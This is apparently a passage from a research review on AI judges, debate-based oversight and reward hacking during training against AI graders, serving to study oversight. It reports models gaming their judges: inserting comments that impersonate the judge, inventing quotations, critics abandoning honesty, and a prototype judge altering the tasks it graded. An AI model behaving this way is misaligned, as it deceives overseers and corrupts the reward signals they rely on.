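Length bias is harder to detect because length sometimes matters. A judge that preferred longer summaries would choose B over A and would seem to understand the tenant's needs. Comparing C and D would expose the bias, because C includes the penalty in 190 words and D omits it in 240, and the judge would still pick D.

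Style may influence verdicts too. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70–75% of their judges' verdicts from simple features such as part-of-speech patterns, and they conclude that the judges decided largely independently of the reasoning in the solutions. This evidence is limited because stronger solvers, who are right more often, may also write differently. Style would then help predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

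Despite these biases, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges in subjective domains agree with people at least as often as people agree with each other. But two judges can agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for fluent writing.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found signs of this among AI judges. Three leading judges scored answers from 32 models in 105,600 evaluations. They ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Giving the judges the same rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement. They agreed least about the best answers, where surface features are presumably least useful for telling good from bad.

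Missing purpose could contribute to these biases. A judge that doesn't know what a good answer should achieve may instead assess how good it sounds. However, Song and colleagues improved their judges' assessments with rubrics that drew on subject knowledge, which suggests that the judges also lacked that knowledge.

### Judges that change the task

Some AI judges replace the task they are given with another one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, includes an example from Curran and colleagues (2024). They examined a prototype judge, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had to evaluate matching tasks in a test of clinical trial design. The judge "solved" some of these tasks by altering the matching problems.

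The prototype may have made this mistake because it didn't understand what grading is for, but it also broke its instructions, so a judge that only followed procedure would have avoided the mistake too. The case involves one prototype on an older model, so it doesn't show how often judges do this.

More often, AI judges grade something easier to see than the quality they are supposed to assess. Li and colleagues describe judges that rewarded fluent text despite factual errors and mistook clear organization for completeness. Another judge graded medical students too leniently until researchers told it to be stricter. In a study of diagnostic codes, judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones. Telling a judge exactly what a hospital uses those codes for might not prevent that mistake, because avoiding it takes clinical knowledge.

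In the 13 healthcare studies that reported simple agreement between AI judges and experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. It was 89% when judges checked 13,290 factual statements from hospital summaries, but 73% when they rated mental-health counselling. Missing purpose could explain this difference, because a judge of counselling has to work out more of what the response should achieve. A lack of skill could also explain it, because recognizing a good counselling response takes more skill.

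Measured agreement also depends on which experts the AI judge is compared with. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Newer models can still be fragile. Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance-corrected agreement with people of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts.

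An AI judge can disagree with human raters because experimenters gave it different instructions, however well it understands the purpose of the task. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three studies that tested AI judges on fluency using the same set of human ratings. The human raters were asked to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Only one study gave its judge that definition, and it added a confusing reference to "disfluency", a term for a problem with speech. Another study gave no definition.

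### Taking sides where people disagree

Some questions have no agreed answer for a judge to find. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 of them, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no answer had more than 70% support.

They tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier, in different roles. When the models answered questions directly and had the option to call a question debatable, they often chose it. As judges, the models compared two answers of up to 100 words, each arguing for one side. They could declare a tie, but all five took sides more often than when they answered directly. When they scored each answer separately, the results were mixed.

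A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this well, because the same models had often recognized that the questions were debatable. As judges, however, they were instructed to assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one side's answer can be better written than the other's even when neither side is right. A judge that picks the better-written answer may be following its instructions. Radharapu and colleagues saw some evidence of this in the transcripts, where judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation.

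Radharapu and colleagues' debate experiments suggest that the judges also had leanings of their own. After three rounds of argument, a judge declared about the same share of ties no matter which models had argued the case. The researchers take this as a sign that the stance comes from the judge rather than the debaters.

The right verdict depends on what the comparison is for. If a developer uses the verdicts to train a chatbot for people of all opinions, a steady preference for one side could push the chatbot towards that side, so a tie may be best. A tie would be unhelpful to a teacher who wants to know which of two students wrote the better essay. In this experiment, the researchers didn't specify the use in the prompt or vary it, so the judges' choices don't show whether the judges understood the purpose. Radharapu and colleagues also accept that a model shouldn't be neutral on every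 disputed question. Alcohol laws differ between countries, for example, and a developer may want a model to give the answer that applies locally.

More recent judges also disagree most where the instructions leave room for doubt. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read 300 conversations and classified the position an AI assistant had taken. Two judges disagreed on 10–22% of the conversations, depending on the pair. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, where the assistant was somewhere between neutral and leaning to one side.

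### Judges with the wrong aim

None of these experiments isolates the effect of purpose, because none changes what the judge knows about the aim while keeping everything else the same. The closest is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions about problems in the field. Researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores also favored that researcher's higher-scored proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and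 the other models did no better than chance.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. Still, general ability did not seem to be enough to score well. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the problem looks like a lack of skill or effort. Fable 5 got 48% right when it used little reasoning and 60% at its maximum reasoning setting. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web.

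But the models also looked for the wrong thing. The rubric told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. That makes sense if the aim is to find research worth doing, because a proposal can answer its question well and still be unimportant. The models saw the same rubric but focused on the question anyway. Judging by the models' explanations, the question drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals responded to the same one, compared with 5% when the questions were different. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

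Fable 5's scores support the same conclusion. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. A judge that guessed, or that lacked the skill to tell the proposals apart, would get about nine right. A score that far below nine suggests that Fable was applying a wrong standard fairly consistently, although 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

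Even so, these pairs are not hard cases, because the rubric explicitly said the judge shouldn't focus on the question, so text and purpose supported the same verdict. A procedural judge that followed the rubric would have avoided the mistake without knowing why the instruction was there. To separate the effects of text and purpose, Baig and colleagues would have had to omit that instruction and tell only some of the judges what the proposals were for.

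## Does hearing both sides make up for what the judge does not know?

A judge that overlooks the missing penalty in summary A might notice it when summary B's defender points it out. How much this helps probably depends on what the judge lacks. Experimenters have studied in some detail judges who lack evidence or skill, but have hardly studied judges who don't know what the task is for.

### Debates about a hidden text

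Debate helps most when the debaters can see something the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge never saw the story. It read three rounds of argument containing short quotations, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time.

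| Help given to the judge | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did.

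In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks, including maths, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate again beat having the judge answer alone when the judge lacked a source text, but it gave little or no advantage when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

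Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is easy to beat because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose its answer, judges were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that choice, judges were much better at spotting a wrong one and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

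Together, the two studies suggest that the debaters in the story experiment helped largely by providing evidence. That kind of help is more useful to a judge who has no time to read an 80-page lease than to one who has read it and can't work out what a clause means.

### A critic for a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues found a setting in which debate helped even though the judge could see everything. In their debates, a critic reviews the proposer's solution before the judge rules on it. In the consultancy they used for comparison, there is no critic. The proposer defends its own solution, so no model has to argue for an answer it would reject. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same company, using 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

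They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts almost everything. The calculation starts with an F1 score for each of the two verdicts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a miss is a right answer that it rejects. For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, and false alarms and misses swap definitions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

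Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 120 / (120 + 40) = 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375. A judge that accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of about 0.79.

The table shows macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100, from the researchers' updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026). The last two columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem itself. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts for this, and no person checked its labels. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

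| Task | Debater / judge | Score with consultancy | Score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 76.6 | 90.6 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2 | 83.3 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 77.7 | 79.1 | 82% | 31% |
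| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 74.1 | 73.9 | 67% | 53% |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points on three pairings, although the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. On the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Out of every 100 answers, they wrongly accepted 7 to 10 fewer than when they heard only the proposer.

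Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions, one of which is that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. In the pairings that didn't improve, the critic was slightly worse than the gpt-oss judge and only 0.7 points better than the small Qwen judge. The critic was better at checking answers than at finding them in all five pairings, including those that didn't improve, so that advantage isn't enough for debate to help.

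The judge must also check what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) whose branch sizes add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program didn't reject smaller totals. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge made up a new test case, traced the program through it and found that the program built a tree with the wrong total.

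The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table in which the program handled zero with a special rule that was not in the code, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairings that improved, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict on 94–99% of questions as judges who saw the whole exchange. Once a critic names an input that breaks the program, the judge can test it, and more argument rarely changes the verdict. With the two Claude models, leaving out the later speeches cut the cost of judging a puzzle from about $1.55 to $0.76.

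A less flattering explanation for these results is that the judge simply adopts the critic's verdict. It would then improve whenever the critic is the better classifier, and later speeches wouldn't matter. On the pairings that improved, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. *When does debate help a weak judge* says the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same judge appears to check almost everything for itself.

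A commenter on the update objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an opponent, and that the method looked more like a more elaborate AI grader. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial. This matters because a weak judge can safely follow a stronger critic only while the critic is honest. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding balanced verdicts. The researchers replied with the plain accuracy figures, which rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on the same three pairings.

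A critic helps a better judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. The debate score hardly changed, while the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5. Adding a good critic therefore improved the smaller judge's score at least as much as switching to the much larger judge did.

The researchers later added three pairings on maths problems, and debate beat consultancy on two of them. But in one of those two, the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with debate and 75.0 when it saw only the answer, so the critic seems only to have undone the damage from the proposer's one-sided defence.

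### Judges who start with the wrong answer

A judge may also begin with a mistaken belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, one true and one false. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or supported exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

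The experiments produced 507 human judgments across five conditions. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The increase with debate overstates its benefit, because the debate group started below 50% and would also have improved by guessing at random. Its final accuracy was only about nine points higher than the consultancy group's.

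People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Participants who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer could therefore keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge disputed factual claims, beating consultancy by 10%. In that study, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

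The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no clear change. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained little because they already knew many of the facts. In the story experiment, by contrast, the judge couldn't know the answer in advance. The small models had more to learn, but they may have been too weak to tell a good argument from a bad one.

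The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. But the researchers had also told these judges to change their view if they heard strong reasons, so the result may reflect how the model handled conflicting instructions more than how it weighed evidence.

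Combining several judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any human method. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy. For AI judges, voting brought no significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

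In seven-member panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. They abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels that benefited from deliberation, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

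### Arguments that win on style

A debate exposes the judge to persuasion as well as evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of persuasive style with detective stories. Working from the same facts, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using anchoring (in which an early piece of information influences how later information is judged), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. They rewrote the truthful side in some cases and the false side in others, which let them separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the truth.

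Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split into about 59 to 41. The four techniques had individual effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself because only a fraction of the participants saw each one. The facts of the story stayed the same, although the longer arguments included one more supporting reason, so their advantage may not have come from style alone.

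The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because participants saw only debates that had already swayed an AI judge. Before the experiment, the researchers showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and regenerated it until at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. But training a debater to win could select for persuasive arguments in much the same way.

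People resisted the techniques better when they noticed them. Only 30% of participants identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful debater always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke second may just have been harder.

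In the lease dispute, the defender of summary A could use the same kind of language by calling summary B "materially non-compliant", which sounds far worse than "a few words too long". A judge who kept returning to what the tenant could lose might be harder to sway, like the participants who focused on physical evidence, but these experiments did not test that.

### What the questions leave out

Legal disputes seem more likely than grid puzzles to involve purpose. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) compares advocates' answers with and without a judge model, using contract tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three set-ups that used the same model for the advocates and the judge, so a judge may not have to be stronger than the advocates to be useful. But the comparison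 doesn't show whether two advocates are better than one. The tasks also had correct labels to score against.

Researchers have good reason to use questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues point out that without them, an experiment could show that debate changed people's minds but not that it improved their judgment. Choosing questions with clear answers also excludes most questions of interpretation. Khan and colleagues, for example, used only questions for which every reader with unlimited time had picked the correct answer and rated it unambiguous.

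Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried debate on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. A later review, done largely by AI models, found ambiguous instructions in 552 of them. One task asked for a series as long as the number of days between two dates, including both dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten days. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them. The test required nine, so both programs failed.

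On the original benchmark, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers attributed the increase to the benchmark's faulty tasks and tests. They revised 768 tasks and removed four whose ambiguity they couldn't resolve.

This was a sensible way to repair a benchmark, but a judge most needs to know the purpose of a task when the task is ambiguous. Someone planning meals for a ten-day trip needs ten entries, while someone booking a hotel for the same trip needs nine, one for each night. The judge can't tell which program is right without knowing who wants it and why. In the main programming experiment, the prompt told the judge to accept any defensible interpretation of an unclear problem. That is fair to the proposer, but it means the judge never has to choose the interpretation that would serve the user.

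Debaters can also share a misunderstanding. In a pilot debate about a maths puzzle, the proposer chose one reading of a phrase in the question and calculated an answer of 300. The critic checked the arithmetic and agreed, but never tested whether the proposer had read the question correctly. The official answer was different. Similarly, if both debaters assume that a word limit is always strict, the judge won't hear the case for summary B.

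### How to test a debate about purpose

A test could use pairs of cases that differ only in who will read the summary, as suggested earlier. Summary B should win when the reader is a tenant deciding whether to sign, and summary A should win when the reader is an office whose form holds only 200 words.

If each verdict is scored separately, a judge that always enforces the limit gets one verdict in each pair right, and so does a judge that always picks the fuller summary. Both score 50% without using the purpose. Researchers should instead give credit only when the judge gets both cases in a pair right. Under that rule, both judges would score zero, and a judge that tossed a coin would score about 25%.

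The correct verdicts would have to come from the people who need the summaries. Researchers could ask whoever set the limit why they chose it. They could also check whether tenants who read a summary make the same decision as tenants who read the whole lease. People will disagree about some cases, so even an excellent judge might score well below 100%.

Each judge should decide the same cases alone, after consultancy, and after debate. The researchers should also vary who can see the evidence about purpose, such as the tenant's email about leaving early. If debate helps only when the debaters have the email and the judge doesn't, the debaters are delivering evidence, as they did in the story experiment. If it also helps when everyone has the email, they are helping the judge see why it matters.

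Some pairs should instead change a detail that makes no difference, such as the city where the tenant lives, to catch judges that react to any change.

The test would also need debaters who lie about the purpose. The defender of summary A could claim that the summary has to fit on a small screen when no such screen exists. A judge can check a quotation against a lease or run a program on a suspicious input, but it often has no similar way to check why somebody wanted a summary. Researchers could have debaters make false claims like this one and record how often the judge accepts them, with and without an honest opponent. If the pattern Elasky and colleagues found holds here, the opponent will help only when it understands the purpose better than the judge does.

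## What happens when a model is trained to win the judge's approval?

A judge that is right about 99 summaries in 100 would outperform almost every judge in the experiments so far. It could still fail badly as a source of reward, because training searches for the summaries the judge gets wrong. If some kind of bad summary scores well, the model will learn to write more like it.

Suppose a judge assesses lease summaries perfectly, except that it accepts any summary ending with "This covers every important term." At first, 60% of the model's summaries are good and one in 100 ends with that sentence, so the judge is wrong about only 0.4% of them. But adding the sentence raises the chance of a reward from 60% to 100%. Once the model adds it every time, the judge accepts every summary and is wrong about 40% of them. Training also no longer pushes the model to write better summaries, because a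 bad summary now gets the same reward as a good one.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias in the judge's scores while the true quality of the answers stays level or falls. This can only happen if the bias varies between answers. If a judge gave every answer an extra point, the same answer would still score highest, so training would proceed as before.

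In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a cheap judge scored every answer during training, and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded answers at intervals. The cheap judge's scores kept rising, while the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, dropping 22 points on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. A constant bias can't explain this, because it would have kept the two sets of scores the same distance apart.

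### How training widens a gap in the criteria

A model can exploit a reward even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge correctly applies a rubric for lease summaries. The rubric gives one point each for the rent, the deposit, the length of the lease, the repair rules and the parking rules, and it rejects anything over 200 words, but it doesn't mention the penalty for leaving early.

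1. The model writes several summaries of the same lease. Half of them mention the penalty, because the human writing it learned from often mentioned such things.
2. The judge scores the summaries. Explaining the penalty takes 25 words and earns nothing, while a summary that spends those words on the parking rules earns an extra point.
3. The training program compares the scores and makes summaries with the parking rules more likely.
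4. The model writes a new batch, and fewer of its summaries mention the penalty.

If each round doubles the odds that a summary omits the penalty, the share of summaries that mention it falls from 50% to about 3% after five rounds. The average score rises the whole time, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from the scores. The gap in the rubric did limited harm at first, because the model often mentioned the penalty without being rewarded for it. Training made these mentions rare because they took up space that could go to content that earned points.

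In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated gaps like this one from ordinary judging errors. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using one AI judge to supply the reward and a panel of three leading models from different companies to check that judge's work. When the judge was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini, many of the gains were false. Of the medical criteria that this judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

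A stronger judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less concise, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid, so adding material usually raised the score.

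The same three models therefore reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they applied the rubric. They apparently recognized faults that the rubric gave them little chance to count. A bias towards long answers can't explain the result, because it would have favoured the trained model. But the overall preferences came from AI models rather than doctors or patients, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once.

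### Adding an opponent during training

In the debate experiments described earlier, the models did not learn from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent could stop a model from exploiting its judge during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

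In the baseline, the model plays Alice, who writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who criticizes the solution before the judge votes. If Alice wins six of the eight votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for being right.

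To find out whether the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0.

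Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those along with 9 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If Alice becomes more convincing without getting any better at maths, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, while the judge's MCC falls to 0.15.

In the baseline runs, Alice's reward kept rising as the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on the test problems.

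| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small, but the comparison makes the baseline look better than it would in practice. The researchers used the true answers to find each peak in accuracy, and a developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that debate kept accuracy from falling after the peak.

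The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. The debate runs also used a learning rate a quarter as large, so each round of training changed the model less. Only half of each debate batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning might explain some of the delay in reward hacking. But when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, both seemed to have mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy still didn't collapse.

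In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so not understanding the dispute's purpose doesn't explain this failure. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

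### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob can exploit the judge too. In early trials without word limits, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob always wins, Alice earns nothing whether she is right or wrong, so she can't learn any mathematics from the reward.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing Bob for exceeding the limit. However, the limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error. They also tried remedies without an opponent, but these did worse than the baseline. For example, when the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

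The standard instructions told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often confirmed them, but later he rarely did, because his reward rose whenever Alice lost votes. When the researchers instead told Bob to make the strongest case against Alice, he ended up behaving the same way. Telling a debater the purpose of the debate therefore had little lasting effect when training rewarded something else.

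When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she also gradually learned from the reward to ignore that instruction, and her peak accuracy ended up close to its usual level.

To test whether a weaker judge would need more debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model quickly exploited this judge. Adding Bob as the critic helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more. Her rebuttal brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. In earlier trials, the normal judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal.

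The arguments were often poor. When the judge was weakened and Alice could not reply, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. When she could reply, she used capital letters and accused him in turn. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, but they admit that his bluster falls short of that ideal.

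In another experiment, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to persuade.

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge, but found that exploitation grew worse. Solutions became more accurate during training, but critics learned to make harsh, unfounded criticisms of correct solutions, so the judge increasingly rejected them.

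Training with an unreliable judge can still make a model more accurate, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. It would be very bad at settling disputes, since it rejects 90% of right answers, but a right answer is still ten times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of its problems, and checking the solutions was also easy. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. The model Kenton's team trained had harder problems and room to improve both as a solver and as a critic. The word limits may matter at least as much as this difference, because the DeepMind critics also took over the debate without word limits. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation,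 because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment.

### Which mistakes do the most damage

Two judges with the same accuracy could produce different models if accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, have some evidence on this from AI agents that operate Android phones. They trained the same agent with four sources of reward: three AI judges and a program that checked the state of the phone. The table compares each source's accuracy, measured against human labels, with the agent's best success rate on the easier tasks.

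| Source of reward | Accuracy of the source | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. Using the program as the judge produced the best agent, but partly because the same program also graded the final test. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The agent had succeeded in 93.7% of the attempts GPT-5.2 accepted, compared with 80.2% of those Qwen accepted, so a larger share of Qwen's rewards went to failures.

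This could explain why the agent did better with GPT-5.2, but Wang and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The difference depends on comparing the best version of each agent, since both succeeded on 25.9% of the full set of tasks at the end of training. The experiment also covered only one phone environment and one way of prompting the judges.

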